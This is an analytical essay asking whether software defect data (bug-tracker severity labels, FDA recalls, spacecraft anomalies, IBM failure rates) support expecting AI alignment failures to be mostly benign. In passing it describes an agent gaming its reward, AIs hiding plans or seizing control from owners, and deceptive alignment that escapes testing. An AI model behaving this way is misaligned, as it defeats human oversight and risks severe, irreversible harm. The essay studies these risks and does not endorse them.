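# Does software defect data support expecting alignment failures to be mostly benign?

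## The argument from software bugs to alignment failures

Nearly every large program contains mistakes, but most of them do little harm. A button is in the wrong place or a report prints an empty last page, and a programmer fixes it in the next release. AI alignment is the effort to build artificial intelligence systems that act as their developers and users intend, and nobody yet knows how to do it perfectly. Some people argue that because imperfect software mostly fails in small, fixable ways, imperfectly aligned AI should too.

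In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, over half of whom gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), who has expressed scepticism about such scenarios since 2018, reports in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that Alexander's own estimates of the chance of extinction run from one in five to one in three. These numbers are personal judgments and vary widely. Records of software bugs seem to be firmer evidence because they describe events that happened. Whether they support expecting alignment failures to be mostly benign depends partly on distinctions that everyday speech blurs.

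### Defects, failures and severity

A *defect* (also called a fault or a bug) is a mistake in a system's code or design, whether or not it ever causes trouble. A *failure* is an occasion when a system in use does something other than what its users required. One defect can cause thousands of failures or none. For example, a payroll program written without accounting for leap years has a defect from the first day, but it may not fail for years, until it runs on 29 February and pays everybody a day short.

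*Severity* is how bad the consequences of a failure are. A one-day error in payroll software annoys people, but the same error in a program that schedules dialysis could kill someone. The word also has a narrower use in bug trackers, the databases where software teams log problems. There, "severity" is a label that a person assigns to a report, sometimes before the bug has hurt anyone.

An *alignment failure* is an AI system acting on aims or dispositions that its developers or users did not intend. A chatbot that insults its users is an everyday example. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a better-known one in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The designers of a boat-racing agent wanted it to race but rewarded it for points, so it learned to circle one area indefinitely, hitting the same targets, and never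 headed for the finish line.

*Benign* means causing harm that is small, noticed and reversible. The leap-year shortfall is benign because workers spot it at once and the employer can add a day's pay next month. A rounding error that takes a few cents from every payslip for ten years is not benign, because nobody notices it. Neither is a leaked medical file, because nobody can undo the leak.

### The argument in five steps

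With those terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Most software defects do little harm.
2. An alignment failure is a kind of defect.
3. So the severities of alignment failures will follow the same distribution as the severities of software defects.
4. So most alignment failures will be benign.
5. So the total risk from alignment failures is small.

None of the writers discussed below sets out all five steps. *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (Alexander, 2023) comes closest, in reporting a view Alexander picked up in conversation with "doomers", people who think an AI catastrophe likely. On this view, all technologies start off buggy, as when new rockets explode on the launchpad or chatbots make up citations. Future AIs will be buggy too, and "most bugs will be fine", because people will notice them and fix them. The doomers make an exception for bugs in an AI's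 motivational system, and this exception is their main point. They therefore concede something close to steps 1 to 4 but firmly reject step 5.

Step 1 can be checked by counting, using the records software teams have kept. Step 2 needs a small correction, because a defect is a lasting mistake, while an alignment failure is an event. In the boat race, the learned habit of chasing points is the defect, and each race spent going in circles is a failure. This correction exposes a gap in the argument. A defect can count as harmless simply because it almost never triggers, however bad the failure is when it does. The argument moves from "most defects do little harm" to "most failures are mild", which doesn't follow.

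With that repair, step 2 is reasonable. Narayanan and Kapoor define misaligned AI as AI that acts against the intent of its developer or user. Unlike in an accident, the system works as designed or commanded, but the design or command did not match what people meant. A wrong design is still a defect in the sense used here.

Step 3 is much shakier. It uses software bugs as the *reference class* for alignment failures, meaning the set of past cases on which a forecast about a new one is based. Insurers do this with car accidents, and it works because next year's accidents resemble last year's in the ways that determine their cost. Step 3 needs similar evidence that alignment failures resemble software bugs in the ways that determine how severe they are. Calling both of them "defects" doesn't show this.

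Narayanan and Kapoor, two of the most prominent sceptics about AI catastrophe, argue that a grounded probability needs either a reference class of similar past events or a precise model, like those available for poker, and that AI risk has neither in any useful form. They direct this argument at people who assign probabilities to catastrophe, but it applies equally to anyone who derives a reassuring estimate from a bug database.

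Step 4 follows if step 3 holds and the gap between defects and failures can be closed, but step 5 does not follow from step 4.

### A share of failures is not a share of harm

Suppose AI systems produce 1,000 alignment failures in a year, and 999 of them are benign and cost $100 each. That is a benign rate of 99.9%, a very favorable version of step 4. The benign failures cost $99,900 in total, and the rest of the year's cost depends on the one remaining failure.

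| Cost of the one severe failure | Total cost of all 1,000 | Share of the total from the severe failure |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $109,900 | 9% |
| $1 million | $1,099,900 | 91% |
| $1 billion | $1,000,099,900 | 99.99% |

Step 4 is equally true in every row. The total harm differs by a factor of about nine thousand.

In general, let *N* be the number of failures, *q* the share of them that are severe, *b* the average cost of a benign failure and *c* the average cost of a severe one. The expected harm is then

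*N* × [(1 − *q*) × *b* + *q* × *c*].

Step 4 amounts to the claim that *q* is small. Step 5 concerns the whole expression, so it also needs limits on *N* and *c*, which step 4 doesn't provide. The severe failures outweigh all the benign ones together when *c*/*b* exceeds (1 − *q*)/*q*. If one failure in a thousand is severe, this happens when a severe failure is more than 999 times as harmful as a benign one, and a disaster can easily be that much worse than a glitch. We should expect severe failures to dominate in this way where losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large losses are rare but common enough to make up most of the total.

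The number of failures also matters because more failures mean more chances for a severe one. If one failure in a thousand is severe and failures are independent, the chance of at least one severe failure in *N* failures is 1 − 0.999^*N*. This is 63% after 1,000 failures and more than 99% after 5,000. A product with millions of users could reach those numbers quickly. If a severe failure is irreversible, there may be no next release in which to fix it, however little harm the earlier failures did on average.

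Reaching step 5 requires another premise, most obviously a limit on how much damage the worst alignment failures can do. The argument therefore needs testing at step 3, which applies the severities of bugs to AI, and at step 5, which goes from "mostly benign" to "small in total".

### Testing, near misses and a ceiling on damage

Hardly any writers who take positions on these questions cite software defect data. The optimists argue from economics and how organisations adopt technology, while the pessimists argue from theories about how advanced AI will behave.

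The economist Robin Hanson comes closest to a software argument. In *AI Risk, Again* (2023), he expects the world economy to enter a transition sometime in the next few centuries, lasting roughly a decade and most likely leading to an economy dominated by AI. He thinks a decade is "plenty of time for today's standard big computer system testing practices" to notice alignment problems. The opposing scenario is "foom", in which a single small AI project stumbles on one extremely potent innovation and grows from tiny to more powerful than the rest of the world combined, while its aims drift and nobody notices or stops it. Hanson grants that this is logically possible but considers it wildly out of line with experience.

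Hanson also describes nearly all of today's computer systems as very well tested. In a comment under *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, a programmer objected that software usually isn't tested this well outside a few fields such as chip design, medicine and aerospace, and that it keeps failing even there. The programmer added that engineers can't easily apply those fields' best techniques, such as fuzzing (bombarding a program with random inputs to see what breaks), to machine-learning models. Hanson answered that businesses track revenue in great detail and would investigate quickly if unhappy customers started leaving. The programmer replied that firms struggle to trace revenue to any particular bug, that customers often find it costly to switch, and that an AI planning a takeover would hardly reduce the company's revenue before it had succeeded.

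Neither Hanson nor the programmer gave figures, but the programmer has the stronger argument. Hanson's mechanism explains why firms fix bugs that customers punish them for, and the programmer agrees that this is why payment and registration pages get close attention. But the mechanism gives much less reason to expect firms to find a failure that customers can't see.

Hanson has a stronger argument about how bad alignment failures could get. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), he reasons that the organisations that make AIs and their customers bear most of the harm from alignment mistakes, so they have good reason to monitor their systems and test them in unusual situations, including for deception. He expects the worst failures to resemble military coups or managers stealing from a firm's owners, which usually don't threaten the rest of the world. *AI Risk, Again* makes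 the same argument in economic terms. If each AI venture is only a small part of the future world, some ventures will suffer the equivalent of a coup, but humanity as a whole will do fine.

This is the premise missing from step 5, a cap on *c*. It depends on there being many AI ventures of comparable power that don't all go wrong together, not on the proportion of bugs that are harmless. Hanson also accepts that some failures might hurt outsiders more than the organisations responsible, and would extend liability law to cover them.

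*Foom Liability* gives the details of that proposal. In it, Hanson claims that for every extreme scenario there are plausibly "many more 'near miss' scenarios", which is his claim that sounds most like a bug statistic. An AI might try to hide its plans and fail, or try to take control from its owners and fail, or succeed at both but have abilities too narrow to do existential damage. Hanson infers this from how specific the foom story is, since a sequence of events with that many necessary steps will usually fail at one of them. The inference is reasonable, but it isn't based on a count of incidents, and its conclusion, like step 4, is a claim about proportions.

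Hanson doesn't go on to step 5, but instead proposes making near misses expensive. The owner of a harmful AI would owe the victims' losses plus a fixed sum. This total would be multiplied by some factor greater than one for each of eight warning signs that contributed to the harm, including self-improvement, intentional deception and fighting the owners for control. With a factor of two and three signs present, the owner would owe eight times the base amount. Someone who thought catastrophes could be ignored because near misses far outnumber them would have no reason to propose this.

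When the economist Robin Hanson cites data, they concern the pace of innovation. In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says he expects concrete signs of trouble before it is too late, because progress mostly arrives in many small steps. His evidence includes citation counts for academic papers and a record of the best locomotives since about 1800. If AI progress is similarly smooth, people will probably see mild failures before severe ones. That warning would be very useful, but it would not limit how severe later failures could be.

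Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on early warning, which they expect to come from how organisations adopt technology. They call AI a "normal technology" because, like electricity or the internet, it is transformative but slow to spread through the economy. They also see it as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They argue that a system has to perform reliably in less critical decisions long before anyone lets it make consequential ones. In their example, a robot is told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They treat deception, where a system behaves well only until it has enough power to misbehave, as an engineering problem that developers can address by inspecting the system's internals, using other AIs to help detect deceit, and building further defences outside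 the system.

They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", by which they mean that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero and that further research might settle the question, not that it is unlikely. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question.

Some of their own examples count against the early filter. Microsoft's Bing chatbot misbehaved in long conversations that its developers evidently hadn't anticipated. A commercial tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in internal validation, then missed two thirds of cases once hospitals used it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite such episodes to explain why risky sectors adopt complex AI slowly. The sepsis tool's job was highly consequential, though they note that the chatbot's was not. They also concede that an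 AI agent controlling almost every consumer device might cause catastrophically widespread data loss, and their remedy is to prevent such concentration. So they think people can limit how severe failures get if they work at it, which is a much more conditional claim than step 5.

### Small errors in values

A separate reassuring argument is that an AI whose values are slightly wrong might do only slightly bad things. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, develops this argument in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), a list of gaps in the standard case for AI doom. She notes that people's values differ, and would probably still differ after any amount of reflection. She therefore argues that a range of values is acceptable, and that rule by an AI with values in that range would be no worse than rule by other humans. Within a wider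 range, she argues, incentives make an agent behave acceptably, much as they restrain most evil people most of the time.

Doom follows only if the gap between the values an AI ends up with and the values its trainers were aiming at exceeds some tolerance, and Grace points out that nobody knows what that tolerance is. Grace guesses that the gap can be very small. Some theorists call human value "fragile" because leaving out one component, such as boredom, would ruin the result. Grace replies that a human face is fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong, yet image generators that learn from photographs almost never omit the nose.

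Grace makes one exception, which is that training might accidentally produce a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the intended values until it is free to act on its own. In that case, *d* could be almost anything. Grace also describes the objections in the post as gaps, some of which may have good answers. Doubting an argument for catastrophe is also different from predicting that the harm will be small.

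The bug analogy weakens Grace's argument, because in ordinary code the size of a mistake is a poor guide to the size of its effect. One wrong character can stop a whole program. If small errors in AI values are less damaging, it will be because learning from large amounts of data differs from writing instructions by hand. That would be a reason to expect AI to fail differently from ordinary software, but under step 3 it fails in much the same way.

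The sharpest opposition comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about advanced AI for many years. In the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI answer no to the question *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?* They think a builder who knew exactly what they were doing could, in principle, design an AI with some tolerance for error. But they say "partial alignment" is "still likely to be catastrophic", and that an AI could act nice 95 percent of the time for many reasons that don't lead to a good outcome.

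Their main reason is that researchers can only experiment on AIs weak enough to study safely. These differ in many critical ways from the first AIs powerful enough to make a mistake irreversible, and a young field has little hope of anticipating all the differences. MIRI's *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) calls it "lethally dangerous" to build superintelligent AI with the wrong goals.

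MIRI's researchers have no failure records to support this either, and their 95 percent is an illustration, not a measurement. Still, they make the same point as the table above, that a system's usual behaviour doesn't determine how much people lose on the other occasions. Grace could accept that, but disagrees with them about what training tends to produce. Grace suspects that an AI ends up with values close to those its makers intended, while MIRI's researchers consider it very likely that it ends up with the wrong goals altogether.

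## How severe recorded software defects are

Many software projects have public bug trackers, so anyone can check step 1, the claim that most software defects do little harm. Of 66,725 bugs that developers fixed in four large projects, only about one in seven were labeled serious, which fits the claim. But the people who fill in these labels often disagree, sometimes about whether there is a bug at all.

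### How a report gets its label

The four projects belong to Eclipse, a family of programs that programmers use to write other programs. Eclipse's developers log problems in Bugzilla, a widely used bug tracker. *Are These Bugs Really "Normal"?* (Saha, Lawall and colleagues, 2015) describes how a report moves through it. Anyone with an account can file a report. The reporter summarises the problem, names the component and the software version, and picks a severity from a list on which "Normal" is the default. A team leader then *triages* the report, deciding whether it describes a real bug and correcting its details, including the severity. The developer who fixes the bug can also change the severity.

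Bug reports usually keep the severity label they were first given. Zhou, Neamtiu and Gupta, in *Experience Report*, collected 441,162 reports of fixed bugs from 72 open-source projects. The severity had changed at least once on only 7% of the reports for desktop software and 8% of those for Android apps. Zhou and colleagues infer from this that reporters judge severity accurately. That seems generous, since a wrong label also stays the same if nobody revisits it.

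When people did change the label on a desktop bug, it was more often because the reporter had rated the bug's severity too low. About 38% of the changes went from Normal to one of the three more serious labels, while 21% went from Normal to "Minor" or to "Enhancement", the label for a requested improvement. Some bugs were hard to rate. One Firefox bug changed severity 13 times in the 329 days developers took to fix it.

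### What the labels add up to

The table adds up the four Eclipse projects. Saha and colleagues left out duplicates, invalid reports and anything labelled as an enhancement.

| Label | Meaning in Eclipse | Fixed bugs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocker | Stops development or testing, with no workaround | 687 | 1.0% |
| Critical | Crashes, lost data, severe memory leaks | 2,253 | 3.4% |
| Major | Major loss of function | 6,447 | 9.7% |
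| Normal | Some loss of function in particular circumstances | 52,722 | 79.0% |
| Minor | Small loss of function, or an easy workaround | 2,869 | 4.3% |
| Trivial | Cosmetic, such as a spelling mistake | 1,747 | 2.6% |

The top three severity labels cover 14% of the Eclipse bugs and the bottom two cover 7%, so people called twice as many bugs serious as minor. This isn't quite what step 1 suggests. Whether most of these bugs are mild depends on the 79% in the middle.

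Mozilla's trackers look similar. Zhou and colleagues grouped labels into a high class (Major and above), a medium class (Normal and its equivalents) and a low class that included enhancement requests. Mozilla Core, the code underlying Firefox, had 101,647 fixed reports, of which 20% were high, 73% medium and 7% low. Firefox had 19,312, of which 9% were high, 79% medium and 12% low. Across all 34 desktop projects, the split was 20% high, 69% medium and 11% low. Across the 38 Android projects, it was 10%, 85% and 5%.

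In Hadoop, a system for processing large datasets, 82% of the fixed bugs were in the high class. The share was 85% in Maven, a tool for building Java programs, and 18% in the Linux kernel, which runs a large part of the world's servers. Hadoop, Maven and four other desktop projects in the sample use a tracker called JIRA, and none of the six has a single report in the medium class. Without a middle option, a bug that a Bugzilla user would have called Normal has to be rated higher or lower, and in all six projects most were rated higher. The percentages therefore don't show that a bug in Hadoop is over four times as likely to be serious as a bug in Linux.

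At the other extreme, all 300 fixed bugs in Sipdroid, an Android app for internet phone calls, were rated medium severity. It's more likely that nobody on the project used the severity field than that all the bugs were equally bad.

### Two people rating the same bug

Popular programs often get several reports of one bug, which triagers mark as duplicates. These duplicates can be used to test severity labels, because two reports of the same bug should have the same severity. Tian, Ali and colleagues (2015) ran this test on three projects in *On the unreliability of bug severity data*. They ignored reports labeled Normal, reasoning that some reporters leave that default in place without thinking about it.

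| Project | Duplicate reports with a label other than Normal | In a group with conflicting labels |
|---|---|---|
| OpenOffice | 422 | 28.9% |
| Mozilla | 1,471 | 36.6% |
| Eclipse | 4,965 | 50.8% |

Tian and colleagues checked by hand whether duplicate reports with conflicting severities described the same bug. They read 1,394 reports in 437 of the conflicting groups and found that about 95% of the groups described a single problem. In some cases, one person had reported the same bug twice and given it two different severities.

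The percentages overstate how often two people disagree. If nine people call a bug Major and a tenth calls it Critical, all ten reports count as conflicting. Many conflicts may also be between neighbouring labels, which would matter less for step 1 than conflicts between Trivial and Critical.

Saha and colleagues checked the Normal label by having students re-rate 500 Eclipse bugs that carried it. Two of the ten students rated each bug, using Eclipse's own definitions. The students had years of programming experience, and nine had worked in industry, but the two raters chose the same level for only a third of the bugs. When the two ratings differed substantially, the researchers read the report and chose the level themselves. After dropping one report that was too vague to rate, they classified 24% of the rest as severe (Major or worse), 35% as Normal, 22% as Minor or Trivial, and 19% as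 requests for improvements rather than bugs.

If the same proportions hold for all 52,722 Normal reports in the Eclipse data and the other labels are correct, the severe share of genuine bugs rises from 14% to about 39%. Using the milder student rating for each report still gives about 23%, and using the harsher one gives about 49%.

Saha and colleagues conclude that lazy reporters are not the main problem, because severity is subjective even for people who think hard about it. Their evidence shows that careful people can still disagree, but not how much care the original reporters took. Two students disagreed about a bug in which Eclipse printed an error message on the screen but failed to write it to the log file. One called it minor because the user could still read the message. The other called it severe because someone who relied on the log would never know that anything was missing.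 The second student had a point, since a defect's harm still counts when nobody notices it.

Students disagreed most often about who would run into the bug. Some treated a crash as routine because programmers see crashes all the time during development and fix them quickly. Others imagined the same crash in a finished release, where the user has to wait for the next update. So even within one program, how severe a mistake seemed depended on where the rater pictured it happening.

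### Reports that don't describe a bug

Some of the reports in a tracker shouldn't count towards step 1. In *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*, Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013) examined 7,401 reports from five Java projects to determine what the developers had done to resolve each one. Of the reports filed as bugs, 33.8% didn't lead developers to correct a fault in the code. The developers had instead improved something that already worked, rewritten documentation, added a feature, tidied the code or done some other chore. Only under 3% of the requests for features or improvements turned out to be bugs.

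*Problems with SZZ and Features* (2019) repeats this analysis on 11,295 reports from a larger set of projects, all linked to specific code changes. In the median project, 42.3% of the reported bugs were not bugs.

The number of bugs that reclassification removes depends on how narrowly one defines a bug. Herzig and colleagues reclassified one report about Jackrabbit, a document storage system that could use far too much memory when it worked with an Oracle database. The developers fixed the problem with a better algorithm, and Herzig and colleagues counted this as an improvement because the program "did not contain any defect". But a wasteful algorithm can reasonably count as a design mistake, and an administrator whose server ran out of memory might call it a defect. Their rules also treat corrections to misspelled messages as improvements, although Eclipse has a severity label for that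 kind of bug.

These misfiled reports probably make software defects look milder than they are. A missing paragraph in a manual hurts hardly anyone, but it isn't a defect in the code, so it isn't evidence that defects are harmless. But Saha and colleagues found that some reporters mark a feature they badly want as Major, which inflates the number of severe defects too.

### Urgency and harm

Even a severity label that everyone agreed on might not measure harm. Eclipse ranks a Blocker, a bug that stops developers or testers from working, above a Critical bug, which may destroy a user's data. That order makes sense for deciding what to fix first, but much less sense as a ranking of damage to users.

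Developers seem to use severity labels to schedule their work. Tian and colleagues emailed about 500 open-source developers to ask what they do with the severity field and got 21 replies. Fourteen said that it helps them decide which bugs to work on first, and only six said that it helps them assess a bug's impact. This sample is tiny and self-selected, but JIRA's design also suggests a link between severity and scheduling. JIRA has no separate severity field, only one called "priority", and researchers routinely treat the two as the same thing.

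Bugzilla has a severity field, meant to describe a bug's impact, and a priority field, meant to set the order of repairs. Yet Zhou and colleagues found that in desktop projects, bugs labelled more severe were repaired faster, while priority made no statistically significant difference to repair time. Severity seems to be used the way priority was meant to be.

Urgency and harm often go together, because developers hurry to fix bugs that hurt many users, but a severe bug can also have low priority. One Mozilla bug had the highest severity and the lowest priority. It stopped everything, but only on an obscure platform, and the developers took two months to deal with it. A bug that slowly corrupts a few customers' records might do great damage and still seem low priority, especially if there is an easy workaround.

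### Medical devices

Data on software that can injure people helps show the harm itself. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical device recalls into three classes by the danger to health. Class I means there is a reasonable chance of serious health problems or death. Class II means the device might cause temporary or reversible health problems, or there is a remote chance of serious ones. Class III means the device breaks the rules but is unlikely to harm anybody.

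*Analysis of Safety-Critical Computer Failures in Medical Devices* (Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues, 2013) found that 1,210 of 5,294 recalls from 2006 to 2011 involved a computer fault. These recalls covered about 12 million devices.

| FDA class | Recalls for software faults | Recalls for other computer faults (hardware, batteries, sensors and so on) |
|---|---|---|
| I (high risk) | 14 (1.8%) | 28 (6.5%) |
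| II (medium risk) | 718 (92.3%) | 377 (87.3%) |
| III (low risk) | 46 (5.9%) | 27 (6.3%) |
| Total | 778 | 432 |

This is some of the best evidence for step 1. Fewer than 2% of the software recalls were in the high-risk class, a much lower share than for other computer faults. Most were also easy to fix, since manufacturers resolved 80% of them with a new version or a patch. Devices can also be recalled without anyone being hurt. NIST, the US standards institute, published an analysis of 342 software-related device failures that led to recalls but caused no deaths or injuries.

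But nearly all the recalls fall in the middle class, Class II, just as nearly all Eclipse bugs are rated Normal. A Class II fault can make a patient ill, while a Normal bug in Eclipse means a programmer loses some function in particular circumstances. Most cosmetic bugs never lead to a recall, so the 1.8% is a share only of the faults that somebody considered worth a recall.

Alemzadeh and colleagues read the manufacturers' descriptions of Class II recalls and judged 155 of the recalls to be safety-critical. Each description either mentioned a threat to patient safety or involved an immediate physical hazard, such as an overdose, an electric shock or a fire. One recall concerned cardiovascular X-ray systems that locked up during imaging, a problem already mentioned in a report of a patient's death. Adding these 155 to the 42 Class I recalls gives 197 safety-critical recalls, or 16% of all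 computer-related recalls, compared with 3.5% for Class I alone.

The same kind of mistake can fall at either end of these scales. In one Eclipse bug that the students rated, refreshing a panel could freeze the program's whole interface. One student rated it severe and the other Normal. In a Class I recall, a communication error could freeze the screen of a hospital device under certain wireless network conditions, which might delay a patient's therapy and cause serious injury or death. Errors in calculation or output were the most common type of failure in these devices, with 335 recalls. Such an error might spoil a chart in an office program, but one Class I recall was for a monitoring station that could display incorrect drug doses.

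The number of recalls is also a poor guide to the number of deaths. Alemzadeh and colleagues examined reports of computer-related problems for seven types of device that had had safety-critical recalls. Systems for processing medical images had 15 such recalls and one reported death. Implantable defibrillators, which shock a failing heart back into rhythm, had two recalls and 293 reported deaths. These reports cover all computer-related problems with a type of device, not just the defects behind the recalls, and people with implanted defibrillators are often gravely ill already. Alemzadeh and colleagues also warn that problems are underreported to the FDA and that its databases contain inaccuracies. Even so, such a wide gap suggests that the number of deaths depends far more on what a device does than on how many faults people find in it.

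### Spacecraft

Small mistakes can also have serious consequences on spacecraft. In *Empirical Analysis of Safety-Critical Anomalies During Operations*, Lutz and Mikulski studied seven spacecraft launched between 1989 and 1999. Operators at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory write a report whenever a system behaves unexpectedly, and Lutz and Mikulski collected the 199 reports that the projects had rated as critical. Their data show what kinds of mistakes become critical in space, but not what share of spacecraft anomalies are severe, because they left out the less serious reports.

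Many of the 199 critical anomalies had mundane causes. Twenty occurred when engineers were testing software after launch and ran into missing files, wrong versions or faulty builds. Lutz and Mikulski were surprised that such common problems caused critical anomalies and not just minor inconveniences. More generally, 35% of the critical anomalies arose from difficulties in accessing or delivering data.

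Only 36 of the anomalies (18%) happened during a critical phase of a mission, such as launch, landing or entry into orbit. The most common remedy was to change a procedure or a document (31% of cases), followed by changes to ground software (23%) and onboard software (22%).

Twenty-seven anomalies led to no fix. In five cases, this was because the spacecraft had been lost. In another eight, the software had behaved correctly but the operator had expected something else. So even the most serious entries in a spacecraft database include reports that don't describe a bug, though such reports are much rarer there than in the open-source trackers.

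How much a fault matters also depends on how well the system can recover. *An empirical investigation of fault types in space mission system software* (Grottke, Nikora and Trivedi, 2010) distinguishes *Bohrbugs*, which are easy to isolate and remove during testing, from *Mandelbugs*, which seem to behave chaotically and are harder to catch. It notes that developers may not need to correct a Mandelbug, because retrying the operation may work. That is a good reason to call many Mandelbugs benign, provided there is time to retry. A spacecraft that has to fire its engine at the right moment to enter orbit may not have that time.

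### How far step 1 holds

For ordinary desktop software, a weak form of step 1 holds. Even if the harsher student was right about every Eclipse bug, slightly more than half of the bugs were not severe, though this is a much smaller majority than in the raw labels. The harm from a severe bug in a program for writing code is also mostly lost time and unsaved work.

Defect records cover only the bugs that somebody noticed, so they can't show how many defects do unnoticed damage. They may also omit some of the worst known bugs. Derek Jones, who writes about software engineering on the blog *The Shape of Code*, cites a study which found that developers handle the really important faults by email, outside the tracker. Jones also complains that researchers rarely have data on how much people use a program, which matters because a bug in a program that nobody runs will never be counted.

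The open-source projects are also a convenience sample, since companies seldom publish their fault records. *Example of an initial analysis of some new NASA data* (2025), a post on the same blog, presents 1,934 fault reports from the development and testing of software for a space mission and calls them "a very rare sample". Data from banks or power companies would be even more useful for judging harm, but none of the trackers discussed here are theirs.

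Step 1 needs different wording for medical devices. Few software recalls involve a high risk of death, but over 90% involve at least some risk to a patient's health, so it would be wrong to call this "little harm". The figures also partly reflect efforts to prevent dangerous faults, since regulators review most devices before sale and manufacturers have strong reasons to test them. Without those efforts, the same code would presumably have a worse record.

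None of these researchers rated the same defects in two different settings, which would be the cleanest way to measure how much the setting matters. Still, the frozen screens and missing files suggest that it matters a great deal. A program can become more dangerous with no change to its code because a hospital starts to rely on it. Forecasting the severity of alignment failures from defect records therefore requires records from software that does similar work to the AI. Eclipse's tracker might be a fair guide to an AI that helps people write code that they then check, but it is a poor guide to one that sets drug doses.

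## How often a defect causes a failure, and what clean records prove

A bug tracker lists each defect once, no matter how much trouble it causes. So even if most defects do little harm, concluding that most failures are mild also requires knowing each defect's *failure rate*, or how often it causes a failure per unit of use.

### IBM's usage data

Calculating a failure rate requires usage data, which researchers rarely have. IBM had it because it charged customers by machine usage. In *What do we know about software reliability?*, Jones (2020) calls IBM's data set tiny but one of the few of its kind that are publicly available.

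In 1984, the IBM researcher Edward Adams published an analysis of whether customers should install fixes for defects that hadn't yet caused them trouble. Installing a fix takes work and can introduce new mistakes, while the benefit depends on how many problems the defect would otherwise cause. So Adams estimated failure rates for the defects in nine IBM products and sorted the defects into eight classes by rate.

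*The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) reprints the results. The first two columns below give Adams's figures for the first product, with the times converted to years. The third column, calculated from these, is each class's share of the defects divided by its time between failures, scaled so that the column adds up to 100%.

| Average time between failures from one such defect | Share of defects | Share of failures |
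|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 34.2% | 0.7% |
| 1,580 years | 28.8% | 1.7% |
| 500 years | 17.8% | 3.4% |
| 160 years | 10.3% | 6.3% |
| 50 years | 5.0% | 9.6% |
| 16 years | 2.1% | 12.7% |
| 5 years | 1.2% | 23.1% |
| 19 months | 0.7% | 42.5% |

The 1.9% of defects in the last two rows cause about 66% of the failures, while the 63% in the first two rows cause less than 3%. A defect in the last row causes failures more than 3,000 times as often as one in the first row.

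In all nine products, 31% to 34% of the defects belong to the 5,000-year class. The products differ more in the defects that cause failures most often. The ninth product has no defects in the 19-month class, and the most troublesome 2.4% of its defects cause about 46% of its failures. In the eighth, the most troublesome 2.5% cause about 69%.

A thousand machines running for five years each provide 5,000 years of use. A typical defect in the rarest class still can't have caused many failures while IBM was counting, so its rate is a probably rough estimate from a statistical model. The data also come from mainframe software of more than 40 years ago, so there is little reason to expect the exact percentages to hold for a phone app.

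Later industry remarks suggest a similar pattern but are less well documented. Microsoft's chief executive said in 2002 that 1% of bugs caused half of all errors. *Are 20% of Files Responsible for 80% of Defects?* (Walkinshaw and Minku, 2018) quotes this remark and an estimate by the software engineers Barry Boehm and Victor Basili that at most 10% of defects cause about 90% of downtime.

Adams concluded that most of the benefit of early fixes comes from removing a few high-rate defects, which users find early in a product's life. Once a program has had hundreds of months of use, the typical customer does better to wait until a remaining defect causes trouble before installing the fix. This is good advice for a customer who loses about the same amount from each problem. But it is based on the number of problems a fix prevents, and a customer whose next problem might be a fire also has to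 consider how much damage a problem could do.

### Fixing what fails

Suppose a program has 1,000 defects. Twenty of them each cause a failure once in 50 machine-years (a machine-year is one machine running for a year), and the other 980 each cause one once in 5,000 machine-years. The average machine then has

20/50 + 980/5,000 = 0.4 + 0.196 = 0.596 failures a year.

The 20 frequent defects are 2% of the total and cause 67% of the failures. After programmers fix those 20 defects, each machine fails about once in five years, which most owners would call reliable. But if a million machines run the program, they still have 196,000 failures a year, about 200 from each of the 980 remaining defects.

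Testing before release would miss most of these defects. If the developers run 100 machines for a year and fix every defect that causes a failure, each frequent defect has an 86% chance of causing one in that time, and each rare defect has a 2% chance. They can expect to find about 17 of the 20 frequent defects and 19 of the 980 rare ones. Fixing these would cut the failure rate by 59% but leave more than 96% of the defects in the program.

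Each further improvement in reliability takes longer because the remaining defects rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give figures from testing a command and control system. After 40 failures in 6,380 seconds of running, they estimate that the program would run for an average of 289 seconds before failing again. After 130 failures in 74,364 seconds, nearly 12 times as much testing, the estimate was 1,054 seconds, less than four times as long.

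Littlewood and Strigini call a defect "large" if it has a high failure rate, even if the failures it causes are trivial. Debugging by use removes the defects that cause failures often, whether or not those failures are serious. Suppose that ten of the 1,000 defects could each kill someone, and that how deadly a defect is has nothing to do with how often it causes a failure. The year of testing would then reveal, on average, fewer than one of the ten.

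Severity and frequency may be related. Engineers search specifically for deadly defects and quickly fix any that have hurt somebody. But code for handling emergencies seldom runs, so its defects seldom cause failures, and when they do, something else has already gone wrong. Adams's classes can't show which effect is stronger, because they contain no information about harm.

For step 1 of the argument, this means a defect can look harmless because the program is not yet widely used. Similarly, an AI model might have an unintended disposition that appears in one conversation in ten million. Testers would almost certainly never see it, but it would appear about 100 times a day in a product that handles a billion conversations daily.

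### Defects cluster in a few parts of a program

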